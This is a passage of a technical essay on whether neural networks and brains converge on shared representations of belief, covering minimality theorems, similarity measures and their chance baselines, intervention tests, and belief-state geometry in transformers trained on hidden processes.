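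Without the requirement about opposite bets, two agents can solve the same task and still have memories that don't match. Suppose the only test is "open the box and see a marble", and there are three possible histories: a classmate said "box", a classmate said "basket", or two classmates disagreed. After a disagreement the odds are even, so both bets are equally good. One agent could use the same memory state for the disagreement and "box", while another could use the same state for the disagreement and "basket". Both would have zero regret, and both memories would be minimal in Nayebi's sense, but no rule could translate one agent's memory into the other's. The corollary does not apply to this set of tests, because no test requires opposite confident bets after "box" and after a disagreement.

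Minimality can rule out graded beliefs. One report of "box" and two reports of "box" both get the label "yes" on this test, although the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.94. If this is the only test, a minimal memory must treat the two histories alike. An agent that tracks the exact probability is therefore not minimal, because it keeps a distinction that does not affect the bet. Two agents that satisfy the corollary here would agree on "probably the box" and "probably the basket", but neither would represent how probable each one is.

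The corollary guarantees only that the two agents' memories hold the same information. The translation between them may be any reversible recoding, however complicated, so a linear probe that reads one agent's memory might fail on the other's. The guarantee also covers only the histories in the evaluation.

Real agents never match each other perfectly, so one question is whether nearly equal behaviour requires nearly equal structure. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies this question in transducers, which are machines with hidden states that receive actions and produce outputs. One example alternates between outputting 0 and 1 as long as the action is "continue", and pauses for one step if the action is "stay". Two hidden states are enough to produce this behaviour. A version with four states behaves identically, and merging its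 states in pairs gives the two-state machine.

Such a merger isn't always possible. Cifuentes proves that for some simple patterns of behaviour, different machines can produce the same outputs without having even approximately the same structure. But if the previous state, the action and the output together determine the next state, as they do when Bayes' rule updates a belief state, each pattern of behaviour has a single smallest machine. Earlier work had shown this, and Cifuentes adds that under mild conditions a small change in the behaviour makes only a small change to that machine. He proves a similar result for linear transducers, which calculate with vectors and allow negative "probabilities". The smallest linear machines for a given behaviour differ only by a reversible linear map, which is a closer resemblance than Corollary 5 guarantees. Researchers have found something like the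 Bayesian machines in trained networks, but Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found the linear ones.

### From matching layers to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi look for a closer match still. In the networks they study, each unit applies a fixed function to its weighted sum before passing on the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. (They also cover a smoothed version called softplus.)

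They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, turns the sums in one into the sums in the other without losing information. In strongly aligned layers, each unit has its own partner in the other network, whose sums are the same apart from scaling. Networks A, B and C, which record the marble's place, show the difference. B is A rotated by 45 degrees, so the two are weakly aligned, but they are not strongly aligned because B's units are mixtures of A's. Each of C's units is a rescaled copy of one of A's, so A and C are strongly aligned. The distances between their points still differ, so strong alignment does not guarantee that two layers arrange their points in the same way.

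The ReLU makes individual units matter. Suppose A's second unit stays at 1 while the sum in its first unit rises steadily from −1 to 1. The first unit outputs zero for the first half of the rise and then climbs, so its graph has a kink in the middle. Over the same inputs, the sum in B's first unit goes from −1.4 to 0 and the sum in its second from 0 to 1.4. After the ReLU, B's first unit outputs zero throughout and its second unit's graph is a straight line. If the next layer of A uses the first unit, its sums will have a kink where B's have none, and no linear map can remove a kink without losing information. So A and B can't also be weakly aligned at the next layer.

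Yamins and Nayebi prove in their first theorem that if two networks are weakly aligned at two consecutive layers, every used unit in the earlier layer has a partner in the other network. A ReLU unit is used if its summed input crosses zero somewhere in the task and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight.

The difficulty of the task then sets a minimum for how many units match. Let d be the number of units in the layer, and let m be the smallest number of used units with which a network of the same general design could do the task well enough. The share of units with partners is at least

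m / d

If a task needs 80 of the 100 units in a layer, at least 80 percent of the units must match, but if it needs only 20, the minimum is 20 percent. If the layer has 200 units and the task still needs 80, the minimum is 40 percent. More units may match, since a network may use more than it needs. At least for networks of one design, the number of units needed (m) also provides the common scale that Cao and Yamins's definition of difficulty lacked.

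Exact weak alignment almost never occurs in practice, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove a soft version, in which partners only have to match to a chosen accuracy. The guaranteed share becomes

m/d − (E/κ)²/d

where E combines the errors in the linear match at the two layers, and κ is a constant that depends on the set of networks and on the accuracy. With 100 units and a task that needs 80, an error three times as large as κ lowers the guarantee from 80 percent to 71. An error nine times as large removes it altogether. Yamins and Nayebi prove that κ is greater than zero but do not calculate it for any real design, so nobody can yet put measured errors into the formula and obtain a percentage.

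### Working back from the output

The "zippering" theorem drops the earlier assumption that two neighbouring layers match, and needs a match only at the end of the network. Suppose the final sums of two networks match up to a linear map. Each network computes those sums from the units in the layer before. If that layer is minimal, with no units that duplicate one another, there is almost always only one set of units that could have produced the sums, so the units in that layer must match too. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier layer in turn.

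The word "almost" is needed because the argument fails for some special settings of the weights. Yamins and Nayebi prove that these make up a vanishingly small part of all possible settings, so a network with randomly chosen weights would have no chance of having one. Training doesn't set weights at random, but they see no reason why it would tend to produce the exceptions, and they leave the question open. The theorem also covers networks of different widths and depths, if their layers can be matched.

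The name comes from a pattern that Imran Thobani and colleagues found in image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. At each layer, the units' summed inputs in different networks were close to a linear match. The match became much worse after the activation function was applied, then recovered in the next layer's sums. Yamins and Nayebi interpret this as evidence that the networks use these units, since the activation function would not make the networks differ if it had no effect on the task.

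If the theorem's conditions hold, the two networks have nearly the same mechanism, because they compute the same quantities in the same order. But the theorem requires their final sums to match, which is a stronger requirement than equal success. Two networks may both give "basket" as the most likely answer to every story about Sally, while one gives it a probability of 0.9 in some stories and 0.6 in the rest, and the other does the reverse. They would have the same score, but their final sums might not match, and then the theorem would not apply.

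There is a soft version here too. The share of matching units in a layer is at least

1 − e² · L₁² · L₂² · … / ((1 − θ)² · d)

where e is the mismatch at the end of the network, θ is the accuracy that counts as a match, and there is one factor L for each step back, which limits how much the mismatch can grow in that step. Take d = 100, θ = 0.9 and e = 0.3. If every L is 1, the guarantee is 91 percent in every layer. If every L is 2, it is 64 percent one layer back and nothing two layers back. A mismatch that can double at each step soon makes the bound useless for a deep network. The real values of L might be smaller, but Yamins and Nayebi do not estimate them.

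### Do brains and large models meet the conditions?

The theorems compare systems that do the same task, which a child and a language model probably do not. The model predicts the next word, while the child predicts words only as part of finding marbles, getting on with other children and doing much else. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that networks trained for different purposes come to represent the world in similar ways. If true, it would make a shared task less important. Yamins and Nayebi regard its support as mostly empirical so far, and expect solutions to different tasks to align much less than two solutions to the same task.

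Even when two systems share a task, we may learn little about belief from the guarantee. Two units are enough to record which of three places holds the marble. If that were the whole task, the guarantee for a layer of 100 units would be at most 2 percent. A larger guarantee has to come from everything else the network does, such as predicting all kinds of text. So if the theorems do imply that two systems must represent beliefs alike, this may be because the beliefs are part of a much larger task, not because belief has only one possible form.

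Minimality is the condition most open to doubt. A large model has far more weights than it needs, but Yamins and Nayebi reply that the relevant comparison is between the number of units a task requires and the width of a layer. A model can waste many weights while using most of its units. They add that larger language models keep improving when data and computing power grow with them, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. This is reasonable, but it does not measure m, the minimum number of units a network of that design needs, because capacity can be useful without being necessary. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating m by removing units or narrowing layers until performance drops. For brains, they only speculate that saving energy favours minimal solutions.

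Language models have already produced a discouraging result. Gurnee and colleagues compared copies of the medium-sized GPT-2 that had the same design, task and training text, yet only about one percent of their neurons matched closely. If the layers had matched linearly and the theorem had applied in full, nearly all the other neurons would have to be unused, which is hard to believe. More likely, the linear match was too loose or the copies were not minimal. Gurnee and colleagues also used a different measure from the one in the theorem, so their result does not refute the theorem, but it shows how far an apparently favourable case can be from the ideal one.

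The design of the systems also matters. Yamins and Nayebi state their main theorems for layered networks in which information flows one way, whereas brains are full of loops. They expect the ideas to carry over to recurrent networks, which do have loops, and cite a study by Ann Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made the activity of separately trained recurrent networks more alike but their weights more different. This suggests that the task constrains what a network computes more than how its connections compute it.

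How closely two transformers must match depends on which part of the network is compared. A transformer keeps a running total, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its results. Yamins and Nayebi prove that units can be forced to match in the sublayers that process each word's activations separately, and that something similar holds for attention heads. For the residual stream, they obtain only weak alignment. Shai and colleagues found belief states in the residual stream, so even if all the conditions hold, the theorems predict only that two transformers' belief states will match up to a linear map. They don't determine how each transformer spreads those states over its coordinates.

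A brain and a model would also have to match linearly to begin with, or come close. The success of linear predictions in the visual system is encouraging, but a model can predict neurons better than its rivals without predicting them almost perfectly. Until someone calculates the constants in the soft theorems, we can't tell whether existing matches are close enough to guarantee anything about individual units.

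### What is left of multiple realisability

The theorems are compatible with Putnam's original point that the same mental state can occur in different materials. Two strongly aligned networks could run on chips and on neurons, and a functionalist would accept that they share a state. But the theorems count against his later claim that the same mental state can go with different computational states, because they show that a task can sometimes determine the computation. That pain or payment has many physical forms is therefore no reason to assume that every task has many computational solutions.

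But they show this only for systems of a suitable design. David Lewis answered Putnam in 1969 with the example of a lottery, which has only one winning number each week, though the number can change from week to week. He argued that pain might likewise have one physical basis in human nervous systems and another in those of molluscs. The theorems support a similar claim, that a hard task may have one minimal solution for each type of network. A functionalist can accept that and still expect another type of system to have the same beliefs in a different form.

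They also exclude some alternatives by assumption. A transformer's memory can keep every classmate's report, which is more than the bets require. Such a memory can still achieve low regret, but the minimality assumption excludes it from the comparison.

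## How representations are compared, and how the scores mislead

Two systems can hold the same information about the marble and arrange it in opposite ways. Suppose one system records the marble's place as a position on a line, with the basket at 0, the box at 1 and the pocket at 3. A second system also has the basket at 0, but has the box at 3 and the pocket at 1. Swapping 1 and 3 turns either code into the other, so both hold the same information. But the distance from the basket to the box is 1 in the first system and 3 in the second, and the distance from the basket to the pocket changes from 3 to 1. The box and the pocket are 2 apart in both, so the order of the three distances is reversed.

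Most similarity measures compare how representations are arranged, so a low score doesn't show that two systems hold different information. High scores can mislead too, and much of the recent work on convergence is a dispute about how often they do.

### Four measures

Each measure starts with n inputs that both systems receive. For each input, let x be one system's activations and y the other's.

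Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each system, and a common version ranks the two lists and correlates the ranks. If there are N pairs and no ties,

RSA = 1 − 6 Σ δ² / (N(N² − 1))

where δ is the difference between a pair's rank in one system and its rank in the other. For the two lines, the ranks are 1, 3, 2 and 3, 1, 2, so the score is 1 − 48/24 = −1, the lowest possible. RSA ignores rotation, rescaling and any other change that keeps the distances in the same order.

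Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how strongly the two sets of activations vary together. Its linear form is

CKA = ‖Cov(x, y)‖² / (‖Cov(x)‖ · ‖Cov(y)‖)

where Cov(x, y) is a table of the covariances between each unit in one system and each unit in the other, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. CKA ignores rotation and overall size, and the few directions in which the activations vary most dominate it, so it can miss differences in fine detail.

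A linear encoding model predicts one system from the other by regression, ŷ = Wx + b, and scores the prediction by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of y. It ignores every distortion that a linear map can undo, including stretches that change which points are close together. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes regression as the typical way to map between brains and models, and cites critics who find arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others who find them too restrictive.

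Neighbour overlap asks which inputs are close together and ignores how close they are. If N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the k nearest neighbours of input i in the two systems,

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

The table shows all four measures for the two lines and for the three small networks that record the marble's place. Network B is a rotated copy of A, and C is A with its units rescaled. The two members of each pair carry the same information.

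| Measure | A and B | A and C | The two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 1 | 0.50 | −1 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Linear encoding (R²) | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Neighbour overlap (k = 1) | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

Linear encoding models are also asymmetric, since one system can predict another without being predicted by it. Network A predicts both lines perfectly. The first line equals A's first unit plus 1.5 times its second, and the second line equals three times A's first unit plus half its second. A therefore matches two systems with opposite arrangements, yet neither line can fully predict A, because no linear map turns three points on a line into a triangle. A's perfect fit is also weak evidence of similarity, because two weights and a constant can fit any three numbers. For this reason, researchers normally calculate R² on inputs that they left out of the fitting.

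### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The recent debate began with a claim much broader than belief. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks with different training data and goals "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same underlying structure.

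Huh and colleagues offered three reasons to expect this. One is the contravariance principle, applied to networks that have to do more and more tasks. The others are that larger networks are more likely to reach the best solution if there is one, and that networks favour simple solutions. They also gave a proof for an idealised world. Consider a network that learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b becomes, up to a constant,

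log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ]

or the log of how much more likely a is near b than in general. If every event produced exactly one photograph and exactly one sentence, these probabilities would be the same for photographs as for sentences, and the two networks would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't strictly hold for them. They also ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech."

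For evidence, they gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured neighbour overlap. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. But the highest overlap was only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that indicates strong alignment or major differences. (*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure would not be enough for shared representation anyway.)

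### What chance alone produces

To interpret a score of 0.16, we need to know what two unrelated systems would get. For neighbour overlap this is easy to work out. Each of an input's k neighbours in one system has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among its k neighbours in the other, so the expected overlap is

k / (n − 1)

With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, as in the Wikipedia comparison, the chance score is 0.0098, so the 0.16 is about sixteen times the chance level for a single pair of layers. With 10 neighbours and a million inputs, the chance score is 0.00001. With one neighbour and three hiding places, it is 0.5, so the 0.67 for networks A and C is close to chance.

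CKA has a higher chance level, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that it rises with a network's width, meaning the number of units in a layer. With many units and few inputs, some of the units in one network will vary with some of those in the other by accident. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact chance level as

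√(D₁ · D₂) / (n − 1)

where D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of directions over which their activations spread. If both are 100 and there are 1,024 inputs, unrelated layers have an expected CKA of 0.10. If both are 400, it is 0.39. Gröger and colleagues mention a similar concern about linear encoding models of the brain, where regressions on many units can inflate the scores.

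Depth can also inflate scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so researchers commonly compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. A network with 48 layers and one with 24 offer 1,152 pairs, and the best of 1,152 chance scores will be higher than their average. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores can rise even if their representations are no more alike.

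Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They pair each image with a random caption, use the same shuffle for every layer, repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers and record its score. After many shuffles they set a threshold τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, and convert the real score s into

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.35. After calibration, the small model scores higher, at 0.25 compared with 0.15 for the large one.

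Gröger and colleagues then repeated the Wikipedia comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. With more able language models, the two models in a pair matched more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods rather than on one global arrangement. Their result removes most of the evidence that global similarity grows with ability, but it doesn't show that the global arrangements are unrelated.

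Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why networks might share neighbourhoods but not distances. In their model, each object has a few attributes from a very large set, and a network represents the object by adding up a direction for each attribute. Objects that share enough attributes are neighbours in any good network, but networks weight the attributes differently, so the distances differ. Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that accidental matches explain the whole effect of width. A wider network has more room to keep its attributes from interfering with one another, so wide networks may really be more alike.

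### How much do the neighbourhoods share?

In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest one percent, but they may not be very similar to it. The nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions. The nearest neighbour in a vision model could then be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in a language model could be a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between the neighbours in vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues instead increased the number of neighbours, k, to keep it at one percent of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed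 stable. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Shi and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than ten out of 1,024, so the fall is at least partly due to the change of scale. That seems right, but it doesn't refute the conclusion about fine detail. Fine detail matters a great deal for belief, because two stories about Sally may differ only in whether she saw Anne move the marble. A network could place those stories close together among a million other texts regardless of how it represented her belief.

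Other replies question whether global convergence has disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs in each system, then counts how many links the two sets share. This score generally rose with ability even after calibration, but the trend flattened when the shared links also had to have similar lengths. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the local result.

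The calibration may also have removed a real trend. Shi and colleagues found that the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, even if the best match is in other layers. In one family of language models, calibrating the best score changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, though the family has only three sizes, so neither figure means much by itself. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested.

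But even these trends depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues capped extreme values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues did the same for the middle layers of another model family, the trends with model size were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. With a plain rescaling instead, they were −1.00 and −0.92. A result that such a minor choice can reverse is not a sound basis for a claim about minds. Shared neighbourhoods at a coarse scale currently have the best support, and global convergence remains an open question.

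### Brain recordings and noise

Brain recordings need a different baseline. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 networks trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They gave the networks recordings of six people watching the same three hours of a television comedy, then compared the networks with one another and with vision and language models given the scenes or descriptions of the scenes.

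Successive moments in a brain recording resemble each other, as do successive moments in a film. Shuffling the moments to estimate the chance level destroys this smoothness and makes the estimate too low. Waehner and colleagues instead shifted one whole series in time against the other, wrapping the end around to the start. The correction mattered in one comparison, where the raw overlap with a vision model rose with the size of the EEG model, but the chance level rose at a similar rate.

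They rated each EEG model by how well its activations predicted standard features of the signal, such as power in different frequency bands. Within each family, the better models were more similar to EEG models from other families, in both neighbour overlap and CKA. Better EEG models also had higher CKA with language models, but neighbour overlap showed no consistent trend. This is the opposite of what Gröger and colleagues found for vision and language, so the Aristotelian hypothesis may not hold for every kind of data. However, the study covered only six people and one programme, so its evidence is limited. It also compares models of brain recordings, and two such models could represent the scalp signal similarly without resembling the brain that produced it.

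Noise makes scores too low. A caption mentions some parts of a scene and leaves out others, just as a second recording of the same brain differs from the first. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, shows that if the noise in the two systems is unrelated,

observed CKA = true CKA × r₁ × r₂

where r₁ and r₂ measure how reliably each system represents the same scene from one observation to the next, with 1 for perfect reliability. Suppose a language model has a true CKA of 0.5 with a vision model and a reliability of 0.6, and another has 0.4 and 0.9. If the vision model is perfectly reliable, their observed scores are 0.30 and 0.36, so the model with the weaker match appears to have the stronger one. Kutlu found a real case. With single captions, a sentence model with 22 million weights scored higher than every language model with 7 billion. After correction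 for noise, it fell behind a whole family of language models on one of the two datasets.

### Testing whether a system uses what it represents

Suppose a unit in a language model tracks where Sally thinks the marble is, but every weight leading out of the unit is zero. A probe could read her belief from this unit, and the unit would contribute to the model's similarity to any brain area that tracks the same belief, even though removing the unit would not change the model's output.

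More observation doesn't solve this problem. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines small networks that read images of digits. It proves that, for any account of their inner workings and any number of observations, some network that fits all the observations will contradict the account on at least 36 percent of the interventions considered.

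The usual test swaps internal states between inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activations replacing that component's own. If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

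Steele and colleagues did the same with Anna's belief that the cup is blue. They copied in only one small part of the internal state from a story in which the colour was red, and the model's answer about what Anna thinks changed from "blue" to "red". Researchers can repeat such swaps over many pairs of inputs and measure how often the output matches the hypothesis's prediction, which *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) calls interchange intervention accuracy.

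### When a swap works for the wrong reason

The part to swap is often a direction in activation space that mixes many units. Researchers search for a direction that changes the output when swapped, but Makelov and colleagues show that this search can find one the model doesn't normally use.

A model could have two units, the first of which is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both, though the model would answer "Paris" if it rose to 1. Replacing either unit's Colosseum value with its Eiffel Tower value does nothing, because the first unit has no effect and the second has the same value for both landmarks. But swapping the component along the diagonal, which weights the two units equally, moves the Colosseum's state from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This turns on the second unit, so the model answers "Paris" by a route that was dormant until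 the researcher intervened. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model, in a layer that contributed almost nothing to the task.

A search that can bend the activation space as well as rotate it is even less informative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough search can match any network to any algorithm. The paper also tested language models on a task like completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The models had random weights and had learned nothing, but the swaps still reached 100 percent accuracy.

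Restricting the search to linear directions blocks this proof, but the diagonal in the example is linear, so the restriction doesn't rule out dormant routes. The restriction can also miss real representations, since some small networks store information in a nonlinear form. Steele and colleagues kept their search linear. As further safeguards, they compared each result with swaps of random parts of the same size and tested it on stories the search had not used. For the mechanisms that select Anna's belief or the fact, they also removed the relevant part during ordinary runs to check that the model needed it.

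Removing a direction is a useful check but not a conclusive one, because removal can also activate a dormant unit. In the example with two units, removing the diagonal from (−1, 0) leaves (−0.5, 0.5), which raises the dormant second unit from 0 to 0.5. A better check is to split the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, then swap only the part that does. In this example, that part is the second unit, which is 0 for both landmarks, so swapping it has no effect.

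Researchers cannot make such swaps between two states of a human brain, so when they compare people with models, the evidence that a state is used comes mostly from the model.

### What a study has to report

Before a match between two systems counts as evidence of convergence, a study should report at least the following:

- How the inputs separate belief from everything else. If Sally's false belief always comes with the same wording, two systems may match because both track the wording.
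- Which layers, measure and preparation of the data the researchers chose, and whether they chose them in advance. They should also report a second measure that ignores different things.
- The chance level for the whole procedure, including any search over layers. For recordings over time, the baseline has to preserve their smoothness.
- A ceiling, such as the score between two systems of the same kind or two recordings of one brain. With long captions, Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models reached 83 to 92 percent of the ceiling for two vision models by CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent by RSA.
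- Scores for an untrained copy of the network and for networks trained on other tasks. If these match equally well, the shared task did not produce the match.
- What the network learned from. If it learned from human text or labels, the study needs a comparison that can tell inheritance from convergence, for instance with a network that had neither.
- An intervention showing that at least the artificial system uses the matching state, with checks against dormant routes.

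## Belief states in trained networks and in animal and human brains

Researchers who design a simple hidden process can calculate the ideal belief state after every observation, which nobody can do exactly for a conversation. They can then check whether a network contains that state, even if training rewarded the network only for its predictions.

### From letters to a fractal

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next letter in strings of A, B and C. It received only the letters, which came from a process with three hidden states, each most likely to emit a different letter. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this process in which the hidden state stays the same at each step with probability 0.7 and switches to each of the others with probability 0.15. The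 resulting state then emits its most likely letter with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2.

Before any letters appear, each state has a probability of one third. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs:

| Letters so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AA | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| AB | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| BA | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

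The sequences AB and BA contain the same letters, but the later letter in each is better evidence about the current hidden state because the state may have changed since the earlier letter.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. A new A moves any belief into a smaller triangle, shifted towards the A corner, and B and C do the same for their corners. Because each letter acts on the results of the letters before it, the small triangles contain smaller ones, and so on. Plotted together, the ideal beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever finer scales.

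Shai and colleagues calculated the ideal belief for each string and recorded the 64 activations in the last layer of the residual stream. They then fitted a linear regression from activations to beliefs and found a plane in the 64-dimensional space on which the activations formed almost the same fractal, with a typical error of about 0.02. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each string was matched with another string's belief, the regression put every string near the centre of the triangle, which shows that it could not produce a fractal from just any activations.

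This process is a lenient test, though, because predicting the next letter nearly gives the belief away. With the probabilities above, the chance that the next letter is A is

0.26 + 0.22 × (probability of state A)

so a network that predicts all three letters well has to calculate something close to a rescaled belief state just to produce its output.

Another process in the same study avoids this problem. It emits two random binary digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. The first digit doesn't help the network predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The regression recovered the arrangement of these states, but only from the activations of all the layers together. The distances between the recovered points agreed well with the distances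 between ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) and poorly with the distances between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31).

The transformer therefore kept distinctions it did not yet need. The evidence about how it arranged them is weaker. If the activations for 36 states point in enough different directions, a linear map can send them to any arrangement, so a good fit might show only that the network kept the states apart. The fractal is better evidence about the arrangement, because it contains far too many beliefs for a regression on 64 activations to place each one individually.

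Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It predicts the binary digits perfectly, but its belief states have no linear arrangement. Since the task can be done without a linear arrangement, the arrangement must come partly from the way networks learn. Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the belief states they found, so their experiments don't show whether the trained transformer uses them.

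### The same beliefs in different networks

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on the letter strings. All of them developed the fractal, which suggests that it does not come from some peculiarity of transformers. Networks with random weights did not develop it. In the transformers and one of the recurrent designs, the similarities between pairs of beliefs matched the ideal ones with an R² of at least 0.99.

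Riechers and colleagues also used processes that no finite set of hidden states can generate. One of them, the Bloch Walk, can be described compactly with the mathematics of a single quantum bit. The ideal predictor's state is a point in a disc and can't be expressed as probabilities over a finite list of hidden states. The networks ran on ordinary computers and received only symbols, yet their activations mapped linearly onto this disc. The activations fitted the disc much better than they fitted the beliefs of a conventional model that looks back only three symbols.

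So these networks represent a compact summary of what the past implies about the future. This summary is a belief state, or probability distribution over hidden states, when the process has a small number of hidden states, but it isn't always one. Cifuentes's linear machines use the same general kind of vector, but they also respond to actions.

This is good evidence of convergence among networks. An artificial process generated the strings, so the networks can't have inherited the match from human text. Training produced the match, since the random networks failed to show it. However, the match holds only up to a linear map and involves only a few dimensions of the activations. It also doesn't show that the networks calculate their beliefs in the same way.

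There is reason to doubt that artificial and human belief representations converge because they serve the same functions. A recurrent network can apply something like Bayes' rule one letter at a time, but a transformer's attention heads have to combine all the earlier letters at once. Piotrowski and colleagues found that attention in a single-layer transformer adds a correction for each letter, which shrinks to 55 percent of its size with each step further back. Under Bayes' rule, how much a letter changes the belief depends on which letters came before it, and a simple sum can't reproduce that. The activations after attention therefore form a fractal that differs from the ideal one. The next part of the layer, which processes each position separately, then transforms this fractal into nearly the ideal one.

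The 55 percent comes from the formula 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of switching to each of the other states, here 0.15. If x is greater than one third, the result is negative, and a letter should count in favour of its state at one distance and against it at the next. Attention weights can't be negative, so Piotrowski and colleagues expected one head not to be enough. Transformers with one head did predict less well, and when the researchers added a second, one head supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones. The task seems to fix the final belief, while the network's design determines the steps that lead to it.

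### One large belief or several small ones

Suppose a child keeps track of a marble and a hat, each of which is in one of three places. A belief state over all nine combinations needs eight numbers, because the ninth probability follows from the rest. If the child tracks the two objects separately, the belief state needs only four numbers, two for each object. This loses nothing as long as information about one object is irrelevant to where the other is.

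Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer tracks several hidden processes with one joint belief state or a separate one for each. They ran five processes side by side and combined their outputs at each step into one of 432 symbols. Nothing in the symbols showed that there were five processes. A joint belief state would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate ones would need 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the transformer's activations, and the beliefs about the five processes lay in nearly perpendicular directions. A wider transformer, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

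The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones, which links the beliefs together. Suppose a classmate reports where both the marble and the hat are, but may have made up the whole report. Finding the hat somewhere else makes the report about the marble less credible too. A network that keeps separate beliefs about the two objects can't represent this connection, so it makes worse predictions.

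At every noise level, the transformers nonetheless compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed at about 10, but with more noise they gradually used more dimensions and became more accurate. The task can't require the early compression, because a larger representation would have predicted better. The compression reflects a bias in how these networks learn, like the preference for simple solutions that Huh and colleagues gave as one reason to expect convergence. Such a bias can make networks alike where the task alone would not, but brains may not share it. Even recurrent networks, especially larger ones, showed the effect less cleanly than transformers.

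### Beliefs about a story

Language models are much larger than these networks, and nobody can calculate the ideal belief state for ordinary text. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, therefore used the model's own judgements as the standard. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, short stories one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they asked it to rate the story's happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust, each from 0 to 10. When the hero of one story fell into a hole, the happiness rating dropped, and it recovered once he had rescued the creatures trapped there.

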